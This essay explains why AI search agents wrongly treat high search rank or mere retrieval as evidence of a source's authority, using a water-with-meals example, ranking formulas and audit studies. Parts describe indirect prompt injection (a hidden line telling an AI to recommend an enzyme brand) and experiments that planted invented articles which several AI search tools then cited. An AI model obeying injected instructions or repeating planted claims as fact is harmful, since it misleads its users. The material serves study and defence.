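# How AI search agents mistake search rank and availability for source authority

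## How a search agent turns a question into an answer

A search agent is an AI language model that looks things up before it answers. It writes search queries, reads the results, and then either replies to the user or acts on what it found. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have modes that work this way. The pages mostly come from the open web, where anyone can publish. A search tool picks them mainly because they match the query and are prominent, neither of which means they are right. The agent makes a mistake when it treats a page's high rank, or just its presence in the results, as a reason to believe the page.

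In the broader technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents from outside the model and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The model's context is everything in that input, including the user's question and the fetched text. A model can also answer from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up.

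*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) gives the example of whether drinking water with meals dilutes the stomach's juices enough to affect digestion. Lifestyle bloggers claim that it hinders digestion. Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, says in *Does drinking water during or after a meal help or harm digestion?* (2025) that water causes no such problem, though people with heart, kidney or liver disease may need to limit how much they drink. Both kinds of page are on topic, so a search can easily return both.

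### From query to answer

The agent first decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, the model searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge such as the fundamentals of science. The water question could fit either description, so suppose the user has asked the agent to look it up.

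The agent writes a query, perhaps "drinking water with meals stomach acid digestion". If the user mentioned a kidney condition earlier and the query leaves it out, the search tool can't prioritise pages about kidney patients, who are one of the groups Mayo Clinic makes an exception for.

The tool then searches its index, the stored collection of pages that it can return, and sends back an ordered list. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) write this list as P = (p₁, …, pₖ) in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* Each result p has an address, a title, a snippet (the short summary shown under the title) and, when the tool can get it, the page's extracted text. The subscript is the rank, with 1 at the top. Suppose two lifestyle blogs come first and second in this search, and Mayo Clinic comes third.

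In this format, the order of the results is the only ranking information the agent gets. It can't see whether the first result beat the third narrowly or by a wide margin, or which factors put it ahead. Anthropic documents similar fields for Claude's tool, which returns the address, title, date of the site's last update, and content. No field records who wrote the page, what that person knows about stomachs, or whether anybody checked it. The address is probably the best remaining clue, since a reader who already knows what Mayo Clinic is can learn something from "mayoclinic.org".

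Next the agent opens some of the pages, with only their titles, addresses, snippets and order to choose by. OpenAI lists three actions for its reasoning models: run a search, open a page, and look for something within a page. The agent can't always read the full page. When Chen and colleagues stored ordinary Google results for their study, they could get only the snippet for about 30% of them, because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading. If that happened with Mayo Clinic's page, the agent might get the statement that water isn't to blame and miss the next sentence, about kidney disease. It would also be comparing two lines from a hospital with a blogger's full article.

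Text from the pages now enters the context, and the amount depends on the set-up. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount. Claude's basic search tool loads every result, while in newer versions the model writes and runs code that first filters the results for relevance. Filtering is sensible and saves money, but a filter working as intended could cut important details from a blog post about water and digestion. It could drop the byline, a note that a doctor reviewed the post, and a disclosure that the blogger sells digestive enzymes, because none of these is about water.

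Once the text is in its context, the agent either answers or searches again. Anthropic says that a single-fact question takes one to three searches and that comparisons can take ten or more. The later searches depend on the earlier ones. For example, an agent that has just read that water dilutes stomach acid may next search for how long to wait after a meal before drinking, and pages that answer that question will tend to rely on the same claim.

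The agent then writes an answer, usually with links. OpenAI tells developers that these inline citations show only the most relevant references, and that the model has often consulted more pages than it cites. So a user could get a confidently worded paragraph that cites one blog, and never learn that the agent had also opened Mayo Clinic's page.

### Relevance, popularity, credibility and authority

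People can easily mistake a source that a search found for a good source, partly because they use overlapping words for quite different properties.

Relevance is how well a page matches the query, whether or not the page is true. The blogs and Mayo Clinic score about the same on that measure, and a blog post that repeats the user's exact wording might score higher. People often use the word more broadly. *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information* (Rieh, 2010) reviews studies from the 1990s in which people who judged documents for relevance also considered accuracy, depth and credibility. A tool that matches topics doesn't assess any of these, even if its makers describe its output as "the most relevant results".

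Popularity is how many people visit, link to or cite something. Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who became a librarian and then dean of Berkeley's library school, used an example to show how it differs from quality, which White (2019) retells in *Patrick Wilson*. A man asks for the best books on Cretan history. If he means the ones experts regard most highly, a librarian can fill the request without evaluating any books, because reporting a book's standing isn't evaluating it. White, who was Wilson's student, thinks this distinction is too strict. He notes that Wilson once named Nehru's *Discovery of India* as the one book to read on India, and that it has since gathered about 3,000 citations on Google Scholar. Popularity among people who know the subject does seem to be some evidence of quality, and better evidence than, say, a wellness blog's popularity with its readers when the question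 is about gastric juices.

Credibility is how believable a reader judges a source or message to be. Rieh gives it two main components, trustworthiness and expertise. A source often has one without the other, as when an honest friend knows nothing about medicine or a knowledgeable professor is biased. She also insists that credibility is a judgment readers make, not a property of the page. Readers can therefore find a well-written falsehood credible.

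Authority is the hardest of these. In *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983), Wilson started from the fact that people get most of what they know by taking someone else's word for it. He called the standing of those whose word they take "cognitive authority", to distinguish it from the administrative authority that lets a boss give orders. He defined it as "influence on one's thoughts that one would consciously recognize as proper" (quoted in Blechinger, 2023, *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset*). It comes in degrees and holds only within some sphere, so Mayo Clinic may have plenty of it on digestion and none on tax law. It also requires other people. Wilson wrote that the last person on earth could still be an expert but could not be an authority, because nobody would be left to be an authority for.

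People can grant this kind of authority to someone who doesn't deserve it. White gives the example of astrologers, who build a reputation by telling the credulous what they want to hear. Judging search agents therefore requires a notion a little different from Wilson's. Source authority is how far a source *deserves* belief on a topic before anyone checks its particular claim. Yao and colleagues define the term in much the same way. They also cite Wilson for the view that authority is "a more objective, source-based property" than credibility, which is an odd reading because Wilson treated authority as a relation between people. They measure it with PageRank, a score that Google built from the links between pages. PageRank may be a workable stand-in, but it measures a kind of popularity, so a heavily linked wellness site would also score well.

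Rieh lists the indirect tests that Wilson described for judging a text on an unfamiliar subject. A reader can consider the author, the publisher, the type of text (people trust a dictionary without knowing who compiled it), or whether the contents seem plausible. The search pipeline tends to weaken the first test and leaves only a web address for judging the publisher. The reader can still judge plausibility, but that is the weakest test for someone who doesn't know the subject. For example, the claim that water dilutes stomach acid and so slows digestion sounds plausible because it resembles school chemistry.

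### The two errors

One error is to infer authority from a high rank, as when the agent treats a top-ranked blog as a better source than Mayo Clinic because the blog came first. This is understandable because people trust those who are trusted by those they trust, which Rieh calls a central feature of cognitive authority. If the search engine is a good judge of sources, its top result amounts to a recommendation. Rieh also describes how this kind of trust can mislead people, under the name "conferred credibility". Google's good reputation can make the sponsored links on its results page seem more credible, because most people don't know that someone paid for them.

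White explains Wilson's distinction between the aid, who can find every item that meets a description, and the consultant, who knows the literature and can say which item is worth reading. A search tool is mostly an aid. Its ranking may be some evidence of reliability, depending on what the formula counts, but the agent has to know what the formula counts before it can treat the ranking as advice.

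An agent can mistake rank for authority wherever the order of results affects what happens next. The order can determine which pages the agent opens, and which fall below a cut-off and never reach the model. It can also influence which page the agent believes after reading two that disagree. Some products rely on rank by design. Microsoft describes a quick mode of its web search in which the model forwards the user's question straight to the search tool and "uses top-ranked sources to ground the response". In its slower agentic mode, the model analyses the results and decides whether to keep searching, which leaves some room for judgement.

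The other error is to endorse a page just because it is in the context, as if someone had vouched for the text by putting it there. Chen and colleagues use "endorsement" to mean turning retrieved content into a claim, recommendation or action that the agent gives the user to rely on. Whether an agent does this should depend on the page's merits.

When a company builds an assistant on its own staff handbook, it has chosen the documents and so vouched for them. In Anthropic's format for this kind of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the developer supplies each document's source label, title and text, so a document's presence is some evidence of its authority. On the open web, an agent reads pages that its own query fetched and that nobody has vouched for.

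Presence can mislead an agent only once text is in its context, and by then rank need not matter. An agent that ignores the order of results and reads all three pages with equal care could still count each page as one opinion and report that "opinions differ" on water with meals, which gives the two bloggers twice the weight of Mayo Clinic. The errors can also occur in sequence. An agent that opens only the first two results may repeat the bloggers' claim because nothing in its context contradicts it.

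### One answer in place of a list

It can still be reasonable to hand a question to somebody else. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can have good reasons to believe something if they have good reasons to think that *others* have good reasons to believe it. A patient who defers to a doctor is therefore being rational. But the argument requires that someone the person relies on, directly or indirectly, has good reasons for the belief itself. If the agent relies on the blog only because it came first in the search results, the user who trusts the agent is not relying on any such reasons.

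Handing the question to an agent also removes a check. A person who searches for the water question sees Mayo Clinic's name next to two unfamiliar blogs. They may still click on the wrong one, but they can see that the sources disagree and use the names to help decide which to believe. Wilson noted that a reader with two conflicting sources has the extra work of comparing them and choosing between them, and he expected few people to volunteer for it. A search agent does that work for them. Chen and colleagues observe that users now rely on the agent's judgement instead of auditing the raw results. Readers who follow the links under an answer regain some of this check, but a link to a blog won't show them that the agent read a hospital's page and left it out.

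There is a precedent in library reference work. According to White's summary of Wilson, librarians searched until they had apparently found an answer and almost never tested it against a second source. Independent checks quite often showed that the answers were wrong, which neither the librarians nor their customers had suspected.

### False evidence and injected instructions

People can also mislead an agent by putting instructions for it in a web page. For example, someone might hide a line in a page about digestion that tells any AI system to recommend a certain brand of enzyme tablet. An agent that complies is following whoever wrote that line instead of its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

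A blogger who writes that water dilutes stomach acid gives the agent no instructions. If the agent repeats the claim, it has done what the user asked, but with bad material. Chen and colleagues distinguish following injected instructions from relying on fabricated evidence because an agent may reject an injected instruction and still use fabricated evidence in its answer. Either kind of text can be hidden. Their test pages include a pair that use the same hidden parts of the page, one for commands to the agent and the other for factual-sounding statements in the third person.

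A filter can detect a command addressed to an AI system because it looks out of place in an article about digestion. But a filter for suspicious commands won't separate "water dilutes stomach acid" from "water doesn't thin digestive fluids", because both are ordinary sentences on the right topic. To choose between them, the agent would need to know something about who is speaking or find better evidence elsewhere. Although some people do plant false pages for agents to find, the blogger may not be an attacker and may simply believe what she wrote.

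## What a search rank measures and when it is evidence of reliability

In the water example, a search tool put two lifestyle blogs above Mayo Clinic. Whether that order is a reason to believe the blogs depends on how the tool ranked them. Commercial engines don't publish their full formulas, but they are well known to rank pages mainly by word matching, embeddings and links, and newer systems also use a language model to reorder the results. One tool may use all four methods.

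### Matching words and meanings

Many search tools start with BM25, a formula that Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others developed for a system at City University in London. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set it within a theory in which a search system should list documents by how likely they are to be relevant. For a page of average length, the formula is:

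score = sum, over the words in the query, of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k)

Here f is the number of times the word appears on the page, and k is a constant, usually between 1.2 and 2. IDF (inverse document frequency) measures how rare the word is. Its simplest form is log(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. In an index of a million pages, a word found on 1,000 pages counts about ten times as much as a word found on half of them.

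The fraction limits how much a writer can gain by repeating a word. With k at 1.2, a word that appears once scores 1, twice 1.38 and ten times 1.96, and the score always stays below 2.2. The full formula also lowers the scores of pages that are longer than average. A writer can still get a high score by using every word of a likely query once or twice.

The score does not depend on whether a page is true. For example, the query "drinking water with meals stomach acid digestion" could match two one-sentence pages. One reads "Drinking water with meals dilutes stomach acid and slows digestion", and the other reads "Drinking water with meals does not dilute stomach acid or slow digestion". Each contains every word of the query once, but the false page would score slightly higher because it is two words shorter.

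The agent's wording also affects the score. If the agent searches for "water dilutes stomach acid", the query already contains the bloggers' claim as a guess at the answer, so pages that make the claim in those words will tend to rank higher.

BM25 gives a page no credit for synonyms, so a page about "digestive fluids" gets nothing for the words "stomach acid". Embedding search deals with this. A model converts the query and each page, or passage of a page, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The tool then compares the query's vector q with a page's vector p, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

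similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The cosine similarity between a query and a page is 1 when their vectors point the same way. Comparing vectors would help Mayo Clinic's page if it used different words from the query. But a claim and its denial are about the same thing, so their vectors usually lie close together.

### Links as votes

PageRank, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed at Stanford before they founded Google, uses information from outside the page. WhyDoMath's *Google PageRank*, an introduction to the mathematics, describes each link as a recommendation of one page by another. A recommendation counts for more if it comes from a page that many others recommend, and for less if that page recommends a lot of pages. The score of a page p is:

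PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × sum, over the pages q that link to p, of PR(q)/L(q)

N is the number of pages, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is usually 0.85. At d = 0.85, the formula can be read as describing someone who clicks links at random but 15% of the time jumps to a random page instead. A page's score is the share of time this person spends on it.

Suppose the web has three pages. A and B each link to C, C links to A, and no page links to B. Each page starts with a score of one third. After one round of the calculation, A has 0.33, B has 0.05 and C has 0.62. After many rounds, the scores settle at about 0.46 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.49 for C. A has only one incoming link but scores almost as high as C, because that link comes from C, which links to nothing else.

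B could be the only correct page of the three. If the owners of A and C rewrote their pages to say the opposite but kept the same links, the scores would stay the same.

Still, people usually choose which links to add, so an agent that treats a high rank as a recommendation has some justification when links helped produce that rank. If gastroenterologists link to the pages they think are right, the score reflects their knowledge, which is presumably why AuthorityBench relies on it. But the formula counts links between wellness bloggers in the same way, and people also link to pages to mock them or because someone paid for the link. PageRank in its basic form also gives a page one score for every subject, whereas authority in Wilson's sense holds only within some sphere. A page's accuracy affects its score only by affecting who links to it. Knowledge-Based Trust, a later proposal, instead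 scores sites by the correctness of their facts.

### Reranking by a language model

A language model can read search results before it orders them. Usually, a method that needs less computation, such as BM25, first fetches perhaps 100 passages, and the model receives them in overlapping batches and returns each batch in a new order. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instructed the model with a standard prompt to rank passages by relevance to the query. The prompt included no instruction to judge whether passages were correct, though a model might still mark down an obvious falsehood.

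Language models can also misjudge relevance. Fang and colleagues cite an experiment by Alaofi and others in which a language model often labeled irrelevant passages highly relevant after the query was copied into them. This is similar to the old trick of stuffing a page with keywords.

In their own experiment, they had seven models rerank 100 passages for each of 129 queries from two standard test collections. They then added a false publication date to the front of every passage, changing nothing else in the text, and ran the reranking again. The dates rose by one year per rank, from 1926 for the passage in first place to 2025 for the passage in last place.

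All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the ranking. The average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and the collection, and one passage moved 95 places. In a second test, four of the models chose between pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then put a 1980 date on the passage the model had chosen and a 2025 date on the other. The smallest Llama model switched its choice in 25% of pairs, and the largest Qwen model in 8%.

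These figures probably overstate the preference for new text. Because the top ten had the oldest dates, even a random reshuffle would make it look newer. The second test has a similar problem, since every switch counts as a switch towards the newer passage. A run with the same date on every passage would have shown how much adding any date changes the results, but Fang and colleagues don't report one. The models were also from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen2.5). The larger ones were generally steadier, so the models of late 2026 may be steadier still.

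A recent date is sometimes a good reason to prefer a page, for instance when the question is who holds an office, but it is a weak reason for a question like what water does to stomach acid. A publisher can also easily fake a recent date by fixing a typo and resetting "last updated" to today.

### The case for trusting rank

None of these methods checks facts, but rank can still be evidence of reliability. A commercial search company loses users if its engine keeps sending them to scams, so it has a reason to rank bad pages lower. Since 2007, Google has penalised sites that sell links. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the final ranking of commercial engines as a mixture of link analysis and quality criteria, such as Google's E-E-A-T (experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness). These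 four qualities are fairly close to what source authority means. If an engine is even moderately good at estimating them, reliable pages will reach the top more often than unreliable ones.

The incentive works better against failures that people notice, such as a shop that takes their money and sends nothing. Someone who reads that water dilutes stomach acid and stops drinking water at dinner will probably never find out that the page was wrong, and may go away satisfied. Software also has to infer expertise from indirect signals. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski's *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* cites Lewandowski's 2012 conclusion that search engines modelled credibility mostly through popularity. Engines have changed since then, but they still can't observe expertise directly.

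*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2023) cites audits from 2014 and 2021 that found misinformation at high ranks. High-ranked results can therefore be unreliable, but an audit of the top results can't by itself show that rank is uninformative, because lower results might be worse. It would help to measure how closely rank follows reliability. Search engines measure relevance more directly, yet Schultheiß and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison in which people judged top results only slightly more relevant than results from far down the list. It would be a little surprising if rank followed reliability much more closely than it follows relevance.

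Zhang and colleagues measured credibility across 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI search engines, but they compared the engines with each other, not the first result with the tenth. Their scores also show that credibility is hard to measure. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which mainly covers news outlets, adjusted to a scale from −10 to 10. Bing scored highest, partly because bing.com, which had a score of 6.3, made up 28% of its cited domains. Wikipedia scored −0.9 and accounted for almost a third of all the domains the engines returned, so an engine could lower its score by returning Wikipedia.

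### Rank as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows what an agent would need to know about the engine:

odds after seeing the rank = odds before × (share of reliable pages that reach the top ÷ share of unreliable pages that reach the top)

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of reliable pages and 15% of unreliable ones reach the top few places across many searches. A reliable page is then twice as likely as an unreliable one to rank there. If the agent initially thought a page equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, seeing it near the top should raise the probability that it is reliable from 50% to about 67%. That still leaves a one in three chance that the page is unreliable.

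Suppose that people who run unreliable sites learn how to raise their rankings, and 30% of their pages also reach the top. The ratio falls to 1, and seeing a page's rank should not change how reliable the agent thinks it is. If they get 45% of their pages to the top, the ratio is two-thirds, and a high rank becomes evidence against reliability. The results list can look the same in all three cases. One proposed defence against planted pages gives more weight to higher-ranked documents, and it depends on this ratio staying above 1.

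The starting odds matter as well. If unreliable pages on a subject outnumber reliable ones four to one, a ratio of 2 raises the odds that the top page is reliable only from 1:4 to 1:2, so the page is still more likely to be unreliable. Water with meals could well be such a subject, because bloggers have written a great deal about it and hospitals have less reason to.

The ratio also varies by query. A seller of enzyme tablets will work hard to rank for "best digestive enzyme" but has no reason to try for "anatomy of the stomach". An engine could therefore have an excellent record over all queries but a ratio of 1 or below on those where manipulation is profitable. An agent that relied on the average would be most overconfident on those queries.

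A high rank can be evidence of reliability without helping an agent much in choosing between two results near the top. Suppose 6% of reliable pages come first and 5% come third, while for unreliable pages both figures are 3%. Starting from even odds, the first result is 67% likely to be reliable and the third 63%. Both ranks raise the probability of reliability, but the difference between them is small, and a hospital's name in the address could easily outweigh it.

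The agent can also make a mistake when the ratio is favourable. Suppose it recognises mayoclinic.org and knows that many medical organisations link to it, so it puts the odds that the page is reliable at 4 to 1. It then notices that the page ranks first and doubles the odds to 8 to 1. If the page ranks first because of those links, the agent has counted them twice. Once the agent knows the signals that produced the rank, reliable and unreliable pages with the same signals are equally likely to rank first, so the ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

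Search rank can reflect information that an agent can't get from reading a page. For example, the engine may have detected that the site sold links or copied its articles. But an agent that has read the page can judge how well the text matches the query, so a high rank adds nothing new to the extent that it reflects that match.

Users can make the same mistake when they check one system against another. Zhang and colleagues looked at domains that an AI search engine cited and a traditional engine also returned for the same query. These domains ranked first in Bing 23% of the time and first in Google 15% of the time, compared with about 10% if they were spread evenly over ten results. Someone who gets an answer from an AI engine and then finds the site it cited at the top of Bing may think two systems have confirmed the answer. If the AI engine chose the site partly for its rank, or both systems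 relied on the same links, the agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### What people do with ranked results

People had the same problem before search agents existed. In the best-known experiment, reported in *In Google we trust*, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007) tracked the eye movements and clicks of college students who used Google to answer questions. One group saw Google's normal order, a second saw the first two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list in reverse. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the short descriptions under them were less relevant. Those with the reversed list looked harder but still found fewer answers.

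An earlier paper from the same team, *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), reports click counts from the same three conditions. Independent judges rated the descriptions, and the team counted cases where a student clicked only one of the top two results. In the normal order, when the judges preferred the first result, students chose it 19 times out of 20. When the judges preferred the second, students chose it only 2 times out of 7. Seven cases is very few, and only 22 students took part in this phase. But in the swapped order, students also clicked the first result more often than the second when the judges preferred the second (10 times against 7).

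Joachims and colleagues called this "trust bias". An engine that learns from clicks by counting each one as a vote for the page will give extra votes to whatever it already ranks first. As a partial remedy, they compared the clicked link only with the links above it that the user skipped. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges about 81% of the time in the first phase, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

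The replication by Schultheiß and colleagues, with 25 students in Germany, had a different result. Position still strongly affected where students looked, but relevance affected what they clicked much more than position did. When the list was reversed, about half of the first clicks went to the bottom result, which Google had originally ranked first. Many of the students were studying library science or a related subject, so they may have been unusually good at judging search results. The students rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but people may rate a link more highly because they have just clicked it.

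Both experiments are about relevance. Williams-Ceci and colleagues point out that other researchers have cited Pan's title as evidence that people find higher-ranked *information* more trustworthy, which Pan didn't test. Williams-Ceci's team tested it in three experiments with 3,196 people, using questions about Covid-19 and shuffling the accurate results at random. Each step down the list cut the odds of a click by about 16%, but trustworthiness ratings didn't change with rank. This held when the researchers replaced well-known medical sites with unfamiliar ones, and again when they used questions on which doctors disagreed. Asking people to rate a result probably makes them think about it more than they would at home, so these ratings may show how people judge results when they are most careful.

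Search rank can mislead even a reader who doesn't treat it as evidence. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) found that people took longer and succeeded less often when the right result was low on the page. Someone who clicks the top blog for convenience and finds it plausible after reading it has formed a belief because of the ranking, even though they never trusted the ranking.

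## Which sources an agent can reach

In the water example, Mayo Clinic's page came third. It could have been missing from the results, because a search tool can rank only the pages it has. The agent would then have had two lifestyle blogs to work with, and good judgement about sources wouldn't have helped it much.

### How a reliable page drops out

The page an agent needs may not be in the search index. Search companies build an index using crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. New pages, and pages that few others link to, are the most likely to be missing.

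An agent may also be unable to open a page that is in the index, because the page is behind a paywall, fails to load or blocks automated readers. The agent then gets only the snippet, if anything. Paywalls also give free copies an advantage. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools for Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* and found that some cited syndicated versions of news articles. A syndicated copy may have identical text, but it lacks the original publisher's web address, which is one of the few clues an agent has to source authority.

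A page's language also affects whether a tool cites it. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to ten AI search tools in March 2026, about half in Chinese and half in English. Of the sites that Alibaba's Qwen cited, 96% had Chinese titles, compared with 24% for ChatGPT, so Qwen is unlikely to cite an English page even if it is good. Ownership also seemed to affect what the tools cited. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, took 24% of its citations from sites that Baidu owns or is closely tied to, almost 14 times the share that those sites got from the other tools.

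### Publishers that block AI crawlers

Some publishers deliberately keep AI companies out, usually with robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a website. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each one may visit, but compliance is voluntary.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared how reputable news sites and misinformation sites use robots.txt. They took 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, the rating service Zhang and colleagues also used, and looked for rules about 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A smaller share of misinformation sites had the file. If working sites without one are counted as open, the figures become about 58% and 7%.

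The gap is fairly new. In archived copies from September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites barred an AI crawler. By May 2025 nearly 60% did, while the share of misinformation sites that did had risen only from 4.6% to 9.2%.

Not all of these rules affect search. GPTBot collects training data, so a newspaper that bars only GPTBot can still turn up when ChatGPT searches the web. PerplexityBot is more relevant because it builds the index for Perplexity, an AI search engine. In January 2025, 39% of the reputable sites barred it, compared with 1.5% of the misinformation sites. If an index would otherwise be split evenly between pages from the two groups, and these rates apply to pages as well as sites, a crawler that obeys the rules would raise the misinformation sites' share from 50% to about 62%.

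The real effect could well be smaller. The Tow Center found that several tools seemed to ignore publishers' robots.txt rules. Some sites also enforce a ban by refusing to send the page, whatever their robots.txt file contains. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting homepages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. When they used the name Anthropic-AI, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused. The rates for ClaudeBot were nearly equal, at 24.8% and 25.6%.

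Site size may also explain part of the difference, since large sites have more staff to maintain such rules. Of the 14 very popular misinformation sites the team could check by hand, 4 barred at least one AI crawler, a much higher rate than among misinformation sites in general. The lists cover mostly English-language news, so they provide little evidence about hospitals or universities.

### Data voids

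A data void is a search query for which few or no reliable pages exist, so any new page is easy to find. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018, and he and the researcher danah boyd described several kinds in the report *Data Voids*. One kind forms when news breaks. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in 2017, so the first rumours had little competition. Another kind forms when people invent a phrase, fill the search results for it, and then encourage others to search for it.

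A void can also exist when good information is available but uses different words from the search. If only wellness bloggers write about "digestive fire", a user who asks whether drinking water weakens it will mostly get results from wellness bloggers, even though Mayo Clinic has answered the underlying question.

Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* describes a demonstration by BBC journalist Thomas Germain, who published a made-up ranking of the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs on his personal website, with himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, ChatGPT and AI Overviews (the summaries Google puts above its ordinary results) had repeated it. Claude wasn't fooled, so an agent can reject a claim even when it comes from the only page on a subject. Hardly anyone would search for this subject, which limits the harm but also explains why no other pages competed with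 his.

### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

Liu and colleagues tested the same weakness more carefully. They first asked the tools 120 questions and used the 17,211 citations in the answers to find which sites each tool tends to cite. On average, ordinary users could post on about eight of a tool's ten most-cited sites. The team then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both.

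In April 2026 they published articles about the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which does not exist. According to the articles, a fictitious institute had found that the protocol reduced cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in fuel tanks by 94.7% in simulated microgravity. They also wrote about an invented ergonomic keyboard and, using an invented statistic, about the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They published one article per topic on each of nine platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

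The team put distinctive names and numbers, which they called markers, in the articles so that they could recognise their own material in an answer. They had checked beforehand that the tools knew essentially nothing about the invented topics and didn't produce the markers. They then asked every tool five questions a day on each topic for a week.

| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers containing a marker |
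|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus Gravity Protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Ergonomic keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages cover only the tools that cited a post on the topic, counting from the day each first cited one. Across all ten tools and the whole week, the citation rate for the protocol was a little under 40%. The eight tools included ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity, the four that mainly serve the English-language web. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), a trade-press account, includes only these four in its headline count and leaves out the Chinese tools. Once Grok had found the posts, it cited them in 30 of 32 answers. ChatGPT took longer to find them and then cited them in 7 of 20.

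The junior programmers result is easy to explain, since people had already written a great deal on the subject. The keyboard result is more surprising because the keyboard, like the protocol, was fictitious. But the questions were about which keyboard suits a purpose and whether to buy it, and many pages about real keyboards could answer those. Whether there is a data void depends on the query, so a page about an invented product can still have many competitors. This explanation is only plausible, since Liu and colleagues note that their topics differed in several ways at once and that they can't isolate a cause.

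The team repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a television programme and a bookstore, with three posts on each. Nine of the ten were picked up by at least one tool. The exception was a storage box whose name the tools apparently misread. Over the full week, 32% of all answers cited a post and 29% contained a marker. DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, cited none of the posts in either round, though it isn't clear whether it rejected them or never found them.

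Where the team published an article strongly affected whether the tools cited it. The team wrote matched pairs of articles about five obscure travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers first. On the other sites, the team needed at least 20 posts before any tool cited one. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citations within a week.

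Removing a page from the web doesn't immediately remove it from AI answers. The team deleted all the original articles after 11 days, but ByteDance's assistant Doubao was still citing the protocol articles when measurements ended four days later. A publisher who withdraws a mistaken page could presumably have the same problem.

The table counts citations and markers whether or not the answer endorses the material. An answer that mentioned the 94.7% figure but warned that nobody could trace the institute would count the same as one that stated the figure as fact. The experiment shows that people can easily get invented material into answers, but it doesn't measure how often the tools present that material as true.

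### What deployed systems cite

Other researchers have audited the sources of ordinary answers. In the largest of these audits, Zhang and colleagues compared six AI engines with Google and Bing. The AI engines were 2025 versions, such as GPT-5 Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the traditional engines listed 10.3. Even so, 37% of the domains in the data appeared only in AI answers, and 38% appeared in both kinds of result.

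The team collected only the first page of traditional results, so a site on the second page of Google could count as unique to AI. The first figure therefore doesn't show that AI engines reach a part of the web that Google and Bing don't. Microsoft's Copilot also supplied almost half of the AI engines' citations, so the figure may be more accurate for Copilot than for the other engines.

The wider range of sites didn't make the AI engines more credible. Four of the six scored between Google and Bing, and Gemini scored lowest of all.

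*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three Google products on 11,500 queries in December 2025: ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, 18% of the pages returned by either ordinary search or AI Overviews for a query were returned by both. The overlap between AI Overviews and Gemini was 11%, although AI Overviews run on a Gemini model. Ordinary search was more likely to return popular sites and the sites of governments and educational institutions. In a separate set of sensitive queries, the two AI products relied on less credible sources than ordinary search did. AI Overviews appeared for 94% of the political queries in that set.

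In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat fact-check 100 claims on five misinformation-prone topics. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. They also measured groundedness, which is whether the cited pages support the answer. Groundedness is worth measuring separately because an assistant can score well on it by faithfully summarising a page that isn't credible.

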